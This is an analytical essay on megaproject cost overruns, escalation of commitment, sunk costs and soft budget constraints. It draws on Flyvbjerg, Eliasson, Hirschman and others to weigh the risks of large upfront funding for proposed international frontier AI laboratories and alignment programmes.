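# Megaproject cost overruns and escalation of commitment: the risk in large upfront bets on AI institutions and alignment programmes

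## Large upfront commitments and two warnings from research

A megaproject, such as a high-speed railway, an Olympic Games or a particle accelerator, costs roughly a billion dollars or more, takes years to build and involves many parties. Most megaprojects cost more than their planners estimated. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Project-management researchers have compared the promises and results of megaprojects for decades, while psychologists and organisation scholars have studied escalation. Both areas of research are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals for AI institutions and for alignment programmes (research meant to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) would require one very large commitment at the start.

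### Why some commitments start large

Most public programmes can grow in steps. A health ministry can open ten clinics, see how they do and then open ten more, and the first ten treat patients whatever happens next. Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argued that some policies cannot be divided this way, using crewed space flight as his example. A moon landing programme that gets only half the budget it needs does not land anyone on the moon. Policies of this kind are threshold commitments, which must reach a certain size before they yield most of their benefit.

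One AI example is a shared international laboratory for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Supporters call it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run jointly. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues (2024) estimated in the think-tank report *CERN for AI* that such a laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026. They put the total cost at €31.5 billion over three years, including €24.5 billion for chips, networking and buildings.

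Starting with a tenth of that and growing would be difficult, partly for engineering reasons. The chips in a large training run have to exchange data constantly and at high speed, so training becomes very inefficient if every member country hosts a share of them. Juijn and colleagues therefore allow five campuses at most. Much of the money also has to be spent early, because a training run needs a finished cluster of machines. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the typical cost of the cluster at around ten times that of the run itself.

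Juijn and colleagues rely more on the commercial argument. They expect a winner-takes-most market, in which users adopt the best model and rarely use the others. A laboratory with a tenth of the money would then earn far less than a tenth of the return, and perhaps nothing. They cite a language-model programme that sixteen EU states share, with a total budget of under €100 million, which they judge far too small to produce a competitive general-purpose system. They therefore claim that "large-scale investment is the conservative option". In their view, a small programme is riskier because it will probably achieve nothing, while a large programme's machines can still be rented out if it fails.

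Competitors also keep advancing while a small laboratory grows. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), by a self-described sceptic of such projects, estimates that reaching the frontier would take roughly $500 billion over four years and at least 3 million chips. The 2024 estimate was 200,000 superchips, which contain 400,000 comparable chips. The two estimates aim at somewhat different targets, and Leicht warns that the newer numbers could be well off, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the threshold rises while a project is still being built.

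All of this is argument and estimate. Juijn and colleagues draw a curve on which only a big project earns a positive return, but they label its values illustrative. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* (2026) describes how distributed training could combine scattered sites into one resource, which would weaken the engineering argument but would not add any chips. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* recommends research bets that do not depend on matching anyone else's scale. In December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries agreed to set up a joint frontier laboratory with initial funding of over €1 billion, a small fraction of either estimate. If that laboratory proves valuable at roughly its starting size, the threshold was lower than the advocates of scale believed.

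Supporters often want the commitment to be hard to undo as well as large. Leicht suggests that member states hand over most of their money, talent and infrastructure access in a form they cannot take back if they leave, since the United States would have strong reasons to tempt members away one at a time. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article for the news service Science|Business, counts treaty-bound funding among CERN's strengths because it has let projects run for decades, far past the usual political horizon. People who study failing projects see a danger in the same arrangement, because money that nobody can withdraw keeps flowing when the work goes wrong.

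### Two research traditions

Research on megaprojects began by comparing what planners promised with what builders delivered. Its best-known author is Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford University. *What You Should Know about Megaprojects and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reported that nine out of ten megaprojects overrun their costs, and that the record had not improved in seventy years of comparable data. *The Iron Law of Megaproject Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2017) summarised the findings as "Over budget, over time, under benefits, over and over again." One proposed cause is early lock-in, in which sponsors settle on one concept before anyone has seriously compared it with the alternatives. Planners also tend to regard their own project as unique, which gives them an excuse not to learn from other projects.

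Research on escalation studies what decision makers do after learning that a chosen course is failing. They can move their remaining resources to something more promising, or persist and hope that the original choice succeeds. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe a documented tendency to persist even when the objective evidence favours stopping. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two attempts to replicate Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, which shaped much of the field. One had a mixed result and the other failed. But the literature extends well beyond that experiment. Dustin Sleesman of the University of Delaware, who reviewed it with three colleagues, found studies of entrepreneurs holding on to failing ventures, government agencies funding weak programmes, and climbers on Everest deciding whether to continue through bad weather. Persistence is not in itself a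 mistake, since many good projects look bad halfway through. A case counts as escalation only if the evidence of failure was available to the people who chose to continue.

### Cost overrun and its baseline

Cost overrun is the gap between actual and estimated cost, as a share of the estimate:

overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) ÷ estimated cost

The estimated and final costs both have to be in constant prices. If planners estimate 150 and the final bill is 180, but general prices rose by 20% in the meantime, the overrun is zero.

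The estimate in the formula is the baseline, and the size of the overrun depends heavily on which estimate one picks. Suppose planners first estimate a project's cost at 100, a government approves a budget of 150, and the builders finish it for 180, all in constant prices. Against the first estimate, the overrun is (180 − 100) ÷ 100, or 80%. Against the approved budget, it is (180 − 150) ÷ 150, or 20%, and both figures are correct.

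In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) measure cost overrun from the budget at the formal decision to build, because they want to know whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. Their critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer to measure from the budget at contracting, which comes later and on average gives a smaller overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the contract budget as a baseline for judging contractors but not for judging the decision to build, because the people making that decision did not yet have it.

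Project managers have a stake in the choice of baseline. When the research behind *Megaprojects and Risk* found overruns on the Great Belt and Øresund links, two large Scandinavian sea crossings, the links' management objected. It wanted a later baseline, set after politicians had approved design changes and the project companies had taken over. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) shows how much the baseline can matter. The average overrun in its set of projects was 19.7% between the formal decision and the start of construction, and −4.5% during construction, so measuring only from the start of construction would have made the projects appear to finish under budget on average.

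Even the formal decision can come too late to serve as a fair baseline. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) explains that the parties sometimes commit themselves earlier, at a "real decision to build", when the estimate is usually lower. If ministers in the example had staked their reputations on the project when the estimate was 100, the 80% figure would be the right measure of how well informed they were, and the 20% figure would make them look better informed than they were. For an AI laboratory, the real decision may come when a politician announces a figure in a speech, years before anyone signs a treaty.

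A benefit shortfall is the amount by which a project's benefits fall below their baseline, which is the forecast its planners made at approval.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, gives the standard rule that decisions should ignore sunk costs and count only the costs and benefits of choices still to be made. It adds that an asset the project has already paid for still carries a cost if someone could sell it or use it for something else.

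Suppose a government has spent 120 on a project that needs 60 more and will then be worth 80. Finishing it gains 20, so the government should finish it, even though the project as a whole will have lost 100. But if the government could sell the half-built asset for 30, it should stop, because selling gains 10 more than finishing. An AI laboratory can't recover what it has spent on salaries and electricity, but it can recover some of what it spent on a working cluster of chips by renting them out, at least until newer chips make them obsolete.

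People do not reliably follow the rule. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) describe a sunk cost effect, in which people are more likely to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it.

Following the rule does not protect against bad forecasts, however, and this is a particular problem for threshold commitments. Suppose a laboratory is worth 120 when complete and nothing before that. The planners estimate that it will cost 100, and the government goes ahead. Once the government has spent 100, the planners report that they need 50 more. It continues, because paying 50 to get 120 is a good deal. At 150, they need another 30, and paying 30 to get 120 is an even better deal. The laboratory ends up costing 180 for a benefit of 120, even though the government ignored sunk costs throughout. Each decision to continue was right given the estimate at the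 time, but the estimates were too low. A record of the continued funding alone would not distinguish this case from escalation.

### Entrenched and unaccountable

Critics' claims that a large project is a runaway or a white elephant are hard to test. Two narrower conditions are easier to check.

A commitment is entrenched if it continues after the case that won its approval has failed. Checking this requires the approval documents, a current forecast and a current budget. The backers of the laboratory in the last example won approval by promising 120 of benefit for 100 of cost. The laboratory became entrenched as soon as its expected total cost reached 150, because that case had failed and the funding continued. Continuing may still have been the right choice, but the original justification no longer held, so anyone who wanted to continue owed the funders a new one.

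A commitment is unaccountable unless a single outside body can both learn how the work is going and change or end it. An auditor who sees all the books but has no say over the budget is not enough, nor is a parliament that could vote to withdraw but knows only what the laboratory chooses to publish. Some AI proposals could weaken these powers. Juijn and colleagues want multi-level security, which can limit what outsiders learn, and Leicht's precommitted funds would limit any one member state's power to change or end the work.

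A project can be entrenched and still be fully accountable, because a legislature with full information and full authority may see that the case for the project has failed and fund it anyway.

### Five claims to test

The warning against large upfront commitments combines five claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. Which of the claims are true affects what a funder should do. If sponsors understate costs but outsiders can still stop the work, a bigger contingency fund and a willingness to walk away would solve much of the problem. The case for refusing a large commitment altogether depends on most of the claims being true at once.

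1. Sponsors will understate the costs. They may do it sincerely, through optimism bias, which is a tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules or better results than the record supports. Or they may do it on purpose to win approval, which researchers call strategic misrepresentation. Records of finished projects can show how large the errors are, provided that the baseline stays the same throughout. They are much less good at showing which motive was at work.

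2. The benefits will fall short. For a threshold commitment this is the more dangerous error of the two. An overrun of 50% makes a success expensive, while a result that lands just under the threshold may be worth almost nothing.

3. Bad news will not stop the project. A test needs cases in which somebody had the bad news and the power to stop, and it has to include the cases in which they did stop. Famous failures are a poor sample, since a project that ends promptly seldom becomes famous.

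4. Nobody outside will be able to correct it. Charters, treaties and contracts settle this more than psychology does, so the people who design an institution have some control over whether it comes true.

5. All this carries over to AI institutions and alignment programmes. Much of the cost record comes from transport projects and other physical construction. A computing cluster is largely a bulk purchase of standard equipment, and its cost may be easier to forecast than a tunnel's. Alignment research is harder to place. Juijn and colleagues call trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem on which any sufficiently ambitious approach has a real chance of failing. That leaves little past record on which to base a forecast of benefits, and a programme could run for years without producing a result that everyone would recognise as failure.

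## Records of finished projects: costs, delays and benefits

### Transport, energy and the wider database

The first large statistical record of overruns came from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries with the estimates made at the formal decision to build. The final cost was higher in 86% of the projects. The average overrun was 28% overall, 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

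Most of these were not megaprojects. The cheapest cost $1.5 million and the average was about $350 million. The sample was also not random. The researchers looked for every project with usable figures, found 343 and rejected 85, including 46 whose overruns were calculated before construction ended. They believe that the true record is worse than their sample, because managers with an embarrassing overrun have a reason to withhold the figures, and managers with several estimates to choose from can supply the most flattering one. This is plausible, but some of the data came from government audits, and auditors may take more interest in projects that have gone wrong, which could make the sample look worse than the true record.

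In *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014) examined 401 electricity projects in 57 countries and put the average overrun at 66.3%. In 2025 Benjamin Sovacool of Boston University and Hanee Ryu published results for 662 energy projects in 83 countries. They included power plants as small as 1 megawatt, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). More than three-fifths of the projects went over budget, and the average project finished almost two years late, as Laura Hurley reported for the university.

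The average cost overrun in the 2025 sample was 40.6%, far below the 2014 figure. Neither figure is a reliable average for energy projects in general, because each depends on how many reactors and solar farms the sample includes. Nuclear plants overran their budgets by 102.5% on average. Hydroelectric dams overran by 36.7%, according to Power Magazine, while solar plants came in 2.2% under budget and transmission lines 3.6% under.

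Flyvbjerg has meanwhile extended the transport database to many other fields. He and the journalist Dan Gardner draw on more than 16,000 projects in *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), a popular book that Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* called "a breezy summary of decades of research". An appendix lists the average overrun for each type of project, the share of projects that overran by at least 50%, and the average overrun among those. Eight of the types are:

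| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 157% | 76% | 200% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Tunnels | 37% | 28% | 103% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Just under half of the projects in this database finished on or below budget. About one in twelve met both its budget and its schedule, and one in 200 also delivered the benefits its planners had promised. In the 2002 transport sample, only one in seven finished on or below budget. The often-repeated claim that nine out of ten projects overrun is therefore a finding about transport, and it may not hold in a new field.

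The transport study's claim that estimates have not improved in seventy years is also weaker than it sounds. Flyvbjerg and colleagues knew the decision year for only 111 projects, so a test by that year could easily miss a real trend. A second test, by year of completion, covered 246 projects and also found none. In energy, cost escalation has been declining since 1976, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*.

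### Fat tails and the single bet

In the table, IT projects overran their budgets by 73% on average, yet only 18% of them overran by 50% or more. Those projects overran by 447% on average, which adds 0.18 × 447, or about 80 percentage points, to the overall average. The other 82% must then have finished roughly 9% under budget on average, so an overrun of 73% is typical of neither group.

Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough to dominate the average. Human height is the opposite, because nobody is five times as tall as the average adult. Adding one person to a group of a few hundred therefore barely changes the group's average height.

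Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, measured the tail of cost overruns in 4,677 IT projects from firms and US government agencies. The median project cost about what its planners estimated, and underruns were about as common as overruns, but the mean final cost was 1.8 times the estimate. The worst overrun was on a small software job budgeted at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000. That job alone raises the sample's average overrun by about six percentage points.

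The researchers fitted a curve called a power law to the projects that at least doubled in cost. On this curve, the share of those projects whose final cost exceeds x times the estimate is

share = (2 ÷ x)^1.3

Of the projects that doubled in cost, about 41% therefore went on to quadruple, and about 12% went on to cost more than ten times the estimate. Actual overruns beyond ten times were more frequent than the curve predicts.

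A power law of this shape has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the sample average converges very slowly as the sample grows. Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and conclude that the average IT overrun does not exist. They base this on a stretch of the extreme tail where the fitted curve has no finite mean, but their best fit to the tail has one, so the conclusion seems too strong for IT projects in general.

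They also offer a possible cause. Their computer model of an IT project has 300 components, each with a planned cost of one unit. About half of the components have no dependants, most of the rest have between one and five, and two have 25 and 75. In each run, one randomly chosen component overruns by up to 280 units. The overrun then passes at full size to that component's dependants, then to their dependants, and so on. After 5,000 runs, the project totals followed a power law much like the real one. This shows that links between components could produce a fat tail, but not that they did, because the modellers chose the links, took the figure of 280 from the worst real case and assumed that problems spread without shrinking.

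A fat tail matters most to a funder with only one project. A company that runs hundreds of IT projects can budget for the average, since the many that finish under budget help to pay for the few disasters. Flyvbjerg and colleagues make this point in their 2018 reply to critics, adding that clients with a single very large project usually prefer a budget with an 80% chance of being enough. Adding 50% to the estimate would have covered 82% of the projects in the IT record, but the other 18% cost about five and a half times the estimate on average, which is more than any ordinary reserve covers. If a threshold commitment overruns by that much, its funder must either find several times the original sum or stop and get almost nothing for the money already spent.

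### Size, type and duration

A 50% overrun costs more on a large project than on a small one, but it is much less clear whether large projects also overrun by a larger percentage.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, reanalysed their 258 projects and found that larger bridges and tunnels had larger percentage overruns. *Different Cost Performance* (2013) reports no significant effect of size in Dutch transport projects. Lundberg, Jenpanitsub and Pyddoke (2011), in *Cost overruns in Swedish transport projects*, found that projects under 100 million kronor overran by much more than large ones. Size made no significant difference in the IT sample.

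The energy results are mixed too. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports that, in the 2014 sample, larger dams had larger overruns, while nuclear plants overran whatever their size. Larger fossil-fuel plants, wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines did better than smaller ones. The 2025 study found a markedly higher risk for projects above 1,561 megawatts, but few solar or wind farms are that big, so the threshold may partly separate reactors and dams from everything else.

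Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers sort projects by size. Suppose two projects each end up costing 100, but planners estimated 50 for one and 150 for the other. Sorted by estimate, the "small" project overran by 100% and the "large" one finished a third under budget. Sorting by estimated cost makes small projects look worse than they are, and sorting by final cost does the same to large ones. The Dutch and IT studies sorted by estimate, which made any tendency for larger projects to overrun more harder to detect.

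The 2025 energy totals do suggest that bigger projects overrun by a larger percentage. The 662 projects had a combined budget of $812 billion and cost $1.358 trillion, an overrun of about 67%. The simple average overrun was 40.6%. The combined figure gives more weight to projects with bigger budgets, so those projects must have tended to overrun by more. But many of them were presumably reactors and dams, so project type could explain much of the gap.

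Project type has a more consistent effect. In both Flyvbjerg's database and Sovacool's, nuclear power has among the highest cost overruns and solar power has the lowest or close to it. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, and a crew that has installed the first hundred knows how to install the rest. A reactor has far more parts that must work together before it produces any power.

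Novelty probably matters too, but none of these databases measures it directly. In the 2002 transport sample, high-speed rail overran by more than conventional rail, and tunnels by more than bridges, but there were too few projects to rule out chance. Hydrogen plants and carbon capture facilities, two of the newer technologies in the 2025 energy study, had significant cost and time overruns.

The strongest result in the 2004 transport study is that the longer a project took after the decision to build, the larger its cost overrun. But a project's length is partly a result of the same problems that raise its cost. The Dutch study is more useful to a planner because it links larger overruns to a long pre-construction phase, when a funder can still change course. In the IT sample, however, overruns did not differ significantly between short, medium and long projects. Delays in that sample had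 a thinner tail than costs, so extreme delays were rarer than extreme cost overruns.

A plan's size is therefore a weaker warning sign than its content. Two AI laboratories with the same budget could face very different risks if one spends most of it on standard computing equipment and the other on machines or methods of a kind nobody has used before.

### The dispute over baselines and samples

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui called the 2002 transport study's conclusions "akin to being fake news". They accept that overruns are a common problem. But as quoted in TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, they argue that the study exaggerates overruns because its sample is unrepresentative, its data are unreliable and its baseline is ambiguous. They also reject the study's explanation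 that planners lie, which is a separate question from how large the overruns are.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui would measure overruns from the contract instead of the decision to build, but projects may still overrun against this later baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that Love had earlier measured 58 Australian transport projects from the contract and found that 95% of them overran.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also cited an Australian think tank, the Grattan Institute, which reported that most Australian transport projects finish close to their announced cost. Its main source was a consultancy's database of 542 projects, of which 34% overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues objected that the institute had removed 56 projects with very large overruns as outliers and had assumed that projects without early cost data had no early overruns. In a set of 51 projects for which the institute's staff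 had collected the data themselves, 65% overran and the average overrun was 52%. This part of the reply is convincing. The largest overruns make up much of the average in a fat-tailed distribution, so removing them makes projects look safer than they are.

The reply is less convincing on sampling. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that their sample is large enough because the results are statistically significant, and that later databases of 806 and 2,062 projects confirmed them. But significance tests deal only with chance, and a biased sample can produce a highly significant result that is wrong. The later databases also include only projects with usable data, so they could repeat the same bias. Outsiders can't easily check this because many sources supplied their figures on condition that the researchers keep them private. The IT study has a similar weakness, because only 29 of the 367 firms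 the researchers approached agreed to take part. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) renewed the criticism in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, calling the data and conclusions artefacts of method.

A study that covers every project in a country avoids much of this problem. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed the estimates for all projects in Sweden's national investment plans between 2010 and 2022, from early planning to completion. He also compared the final costs of all projects finished between 2004 and 2022 with the estimates at the decision stage. The estimates rose considerably during planning, but by the final decision they were close to the eventual cost on average. The increases were very uneven. Between one national plan and the next, the most common change was close to zero, but the average was 20 to 30%.

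Sweden is one country with an established planning system, and others may do worse. But the result shows that estimates at the final decision are not always too low, and it suggests that the greater risk comes earlier. By the final decision, a Swedish project may have been in the national plan for years, and politicians may already have committed to building it. Proposals for large AI institutions are mostly at the early stage, where the Swedish estimates were least reliable.

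### Benefits

There is much less evidence on benefits than on costs. Almost every project has a final bill, but few sponsors return years later to measure what the project achieved. Transport is again the best-documented field, because researchers can count passengers and vehicles.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects. Nine out of ten rail projects carried fewer passengers than forecast, and on average rail passenger numbers were about half the forecast. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but in both directions, and average traffic was slightly higher than forecast. The comparison used traffic in the first year of operation, which can understate later rail use because passengers can take several years to change their habits, but a line that opens at half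 its forecast would have to double its ridership to meet it.

Cost overruns and benefit shortfalls compound each other. If a railway has the 2002 study's average cost overrun of 45% and attracts half the forecast passengers, it carries about a third as many passengers per unit of money as its planners promised (0.5 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 0.34). A project whose forecast benefits comfortably exceeded its costs can therefore turn out not to be worthwhile, even if neither error is unusual for that type of project.

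Passenger numbers are only a proxy for a railway's benefits. A railway may also raise land values or cut pollution, which passenger numbers don't measure. The benefits of research are even harder to measure, because a programme may fail at its stated aim and still produce something valuable that nobody forecast.

### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), after studying eleven projects that the World Bank had financed, that such surprises were common enough to justify some ignorance. Hirschman's reasoning was that people underestimate the difficulties of a project, but they also underestimate their own ability to solve problems. Someone who foresaw all the difficulties but not the solutions would never start. Ignorance of the difficulties corrects for this, and so leads cautious people to start projects that turn out well.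 Hirschman called this mechanism the hiding hand.

One of Hirschman's examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. The planners had sited it close to large bamboo forests, which were to supply its pulp. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does once in several decades. The managers brought in bamboo by river from other parts of the country and began to look for faster-growing plants. If the planners had known about the flowering, they might never have built the mill. Hirschman thought the emergency gave the mill a more varied and secure supply than the original plan would have done.

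Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the idea in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016), using the database of 2,062 projects. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. This happened in only about a fifth of the projects. In the rest, planners had failed to foresee low benefits as well as high costs. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that Hirschman had mistaken a rare case for a general rule.

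Lavagnon Ika, a project-management researcher, objected in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that tests of this kind misrepresent Hirschman's argument. Hirschman was interested in how people respond to trouble and in effects that appear over many years, and comparing forecast and actual figures captures little of either. Philipp Lepenies also argued that year, in *Statistical tests as a hindrance to understanding*, that Hirschman had never meant the hiding hand as a statistical law.

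Another weakness of the test is that it measures whether projects beat their forecasts, while Hirschman's claim was about whether they were worth doing and whether anyone would have done them with full knowledge. Suppose planners promise benefits of 200 for a cost of 100, and the project delivers the 200 but costs 150. The test counts this project against Hirschman, because its cost rose and its benefits did not. Yet it was worth building, and if an honest estimate of 150 would have deterred the sponsors, their ignorance of the true cost did some good.

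The figures still count against using the hiding hand to defend optimistic plans. Hirschman's argument depends on unexpected benefits being common enough to offset unexpected costs, and in most of the 2,062 projects they did not offset them. His eleven cases show that a troubled project can be rescued, but they are too few to establish how often this happens. A rescue is also easier if a project can change its aims or methods halfway. The managers at Karnaphuli, for example, could switch suppliers and keep making paper. A project has less room to improvise if it yields nothing until it is complete and its sponsors have fixed its design by treaty.

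### Projects missing from the record

None of these databases contains anything close to a frontier AI laboratory. The IT projects are the nearest in subject, but their average estimated cost was $6.6 million and the largest estimate was under $600 million. The 2024 proposal for a "CERN for AI" would cost more than fifty times that largest estimate. Power stations and railways are closer in scale, but they mostly use established technology for a known purpose. An AI laboratory's building and power supply could resemble projects in the databases, but its research programme, which would have to produce most of the benefits, would have no counterpart there.

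The record also leaves out proposals that nobody built. Sponsors rejected some because their honest estimates were too high, and others might have been excellent investments. Without data on these proposals, a researcher can measure how far approved projects missed their forecasts, but not whether a more cautious funder would have done better overall. That funder would have avoided some disasters but also missed some successes, and a list of overruns includes only the disasters.

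Projects that began and then stopped are mostly missing too. The IT researchers left out terminated projects because organisations seldom keep their final figures, and they argue that including them would make the record look worse. That is not certain for cost overruns, because a project cancelled halfway through its budget has no overrun, though it may have no benefits either. The omission matters more for escalation, because a database without these cases can't show how often bad news leads sponsors to cancel a project.

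## Models of why weak projects are approved and then continued

Economists have modelled why project estimates are low and why funders keep paying once they know this. Records of finished projects do not show the reasons for either decision. The models show which explanations are consistent with the records and what each would imply for a funder, though they cannot establish what happened on any particular project.

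### Why approved estimates are too low

Optimism bias is the most charitable of the usual explanations for low estimates. Planners picture the work going roughly to plan and fail to imagine most of the ways it could go wrong. Eliasson suspects that planners are more biased than other people, because optimists are more likely to become project managers and lobbyists.

Strategic misrepresentation requires sponsors who know their estimates are too low. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, described the practice openly after a transport terminal in the city went about $300 million over budget. Brown wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment" and that nobody would approve anything if people knew the real cost from the start.

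Flyvbjerg mostly blamed misrepresentation in his early papers and optimism in his later ones. In 2009 he argued that honest mistakes would scatter more evenly around zero, so persistent underestimation must have some other cause. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that this does not follow, because choosing between projects can produce overruns by itself.

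Suppose a government has three candidate railway lines and money for one. Each would actually cost 100 and gets an estimate of 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, so nobody is biased or lying. The government builds the line with the lowest estimate. At least one line has an estimate of 80 in 19 of the 27 possible combinations. Across all 27, the winning estimate averages about 87, although the line still costs 100. With ten candidates, the winning estimate averages about 80, because at least one of them almost always gets an estimate of 80.

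Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, since the highest bidder for an item of uncertain value has usually overestimated its value. Governments overestimate benefits in the same way when they pick the projects that look most useful. A stricter approval test makes the average disappointment larger, because the projects that pass tend to have larger overestimates. But the test still selects better projects than a random draw would, so noisy estimates are no reason to stop comparing projects.

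Eliasson and Fosgerau estimated how large the effect could be using 461 road and rail investments that had competed for places in Sweden's national plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and had a simulated planner pick the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the planner underestimated the chosen projects' costs and overestimated their benefits by about 15% on average. With a standard deviation of 50%, both figures rose to around 30%. The average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could account for many of them.

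However, the simulation assumes how large the errors are and that the estimates decide which projects go ahead. Some studies have found that benefit-cost ratios had little or no influence on which roads governments built. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost alone nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that planners use rough guesses to drop many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate.

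Their result also needs more than the condition they impose, which is that forecasts be right on average across all candidates. A planner can meet that condition and still avoid the disappointment. In the railway example, a planner who knew that such lines cost 100 would ignore the differences between the three estimates and budget 100. More generally, a planner who moves each estimate the right distance towards the average for similar projects can choose the best-looking ones and not be disappointed on average. Selection therefore causes overruns among honest planners only when they correct their estimates too little or not at all.

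Honest planners can also underestimate costs by forecasting the most likely cost instead of the average. If a tunnel has an 80% chance of costing 100 and a 20% chance of costing 300, its most likely cost is 100 but its average cost is 140. Eliasson thinks early Swedish estimates were of the most likely cost, judging by how unevenly they later rose.

### Telling the explanations apart

The cleanest test of whether selection causes overruns would be a lottery. Suppose a government collected estimates for a hundred projects and only then announced that it would build thirty of them, drawn at random. Overruns among the thirty could still result from optimism or misrepresentation, because the sponsors wrote their estimates expecting a contest, but not from selection, because the estimates had no influence on the draw. To distinguish optimism from misrepresentation, the government could ask the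 sponsors to bet their own money on the final cost. An optimistic sponsor would bet on the figure in the proposal, while a sponsor who had lied would bet on a higher one.

Eliasson and Fosgerau propose a weaker test that needs only finished projects. If projects are selected on the basis of their forecasts, and errors are simply added to the true value, forecasts should be most exaggerated for the projects that turn out worst, because a good project could win approval without a lucky forecast. Optimism that inflated every forecast by the same amount would not produce this pattern, but misrepresentation might, because the sponsors of weak projects have more to hide.

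The Swedish record counts against some simple versions of each account. Eliasson found that costs rose by almost 60% on average during planning, before a project was ready to build, and by only about 7% afterwards. If the estimators' methods always produced low figures, the late estimates should have been too low as well. The Swedish Transport Administration, which makes the estimates, also has no obvious reason to lie, because its budget depends on total government grants and not on the estimate for any one project. Local interests do have a reason, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

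Eliasson concludes that the cause matters little, because the remedy in every case is to reconsider the project when its cost rises and cancel it if necessary. That is good advice for a funder who can cancel, but one who can't has to get the first estimate right, and then the cause matters a great deal. For example, fining sponsors for low estimates would deter some lies but do much less about sincere optimism.

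### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of a soft budget constraint, a spending limit that everyone expects the funder to relax once the money runs out. He had in mind socialist enterprises that could count on the state to cover their losses. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) note in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* that economists now apply the idea to market economies too.

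Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed how a rational funder can end up financing a weak project. Suppose a project costs 10 in its first stage and 6 in its second, and returns 8 on completion. Nobody who knew this would approve it, since it costs 16 in total and returns only 8. But once the first 10 is spent, the funder is right to finish, because paying another 6 to get 8 back reduces the total loss from 10 to 8.

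In this model, the sponsor knows from the start that the project will need a second payment, but the funder can't distinguish it from a quick project that costs 10 and returns 15. The sponsor gains standing if the project is completed and loses standing if the funder stops it halfway, so a sponsor who expected the funder to stop would never apply. The funder would therefore like to announce that it will never make a second payment. But sponsors can work out that the funder will be 2 better off making the second payment than stopping, so they apply anyway.

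If 80% of proposals are quick, the funder gains 5 on each quick one and loses 8 on each slow one, an average gain of 2.4 per proposal. If the funder could credibly threaten to stop funding slow projects, their sponsors would stay away and the average would be 4, counting their missing proposals as zero. Funding everyone remains profitable as long as at least 62% of proposals are quick, so a sensible funder can keep approving bad projects indefinitely.

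Splitting the money between funders can make the threat to stop funding believable. The return of 8 depends partly on how well the first funder supervises the work. A second funder who supplies the 6 will want a share of the return, and that share can't depend on the supervision because the second funder can't observe it. The first funder then keeps less of any gain from better supervision, so it supervises less. If the return drops to 5 as a result, nobody will pay 6 to get it, and slow sponsors no longer apply.

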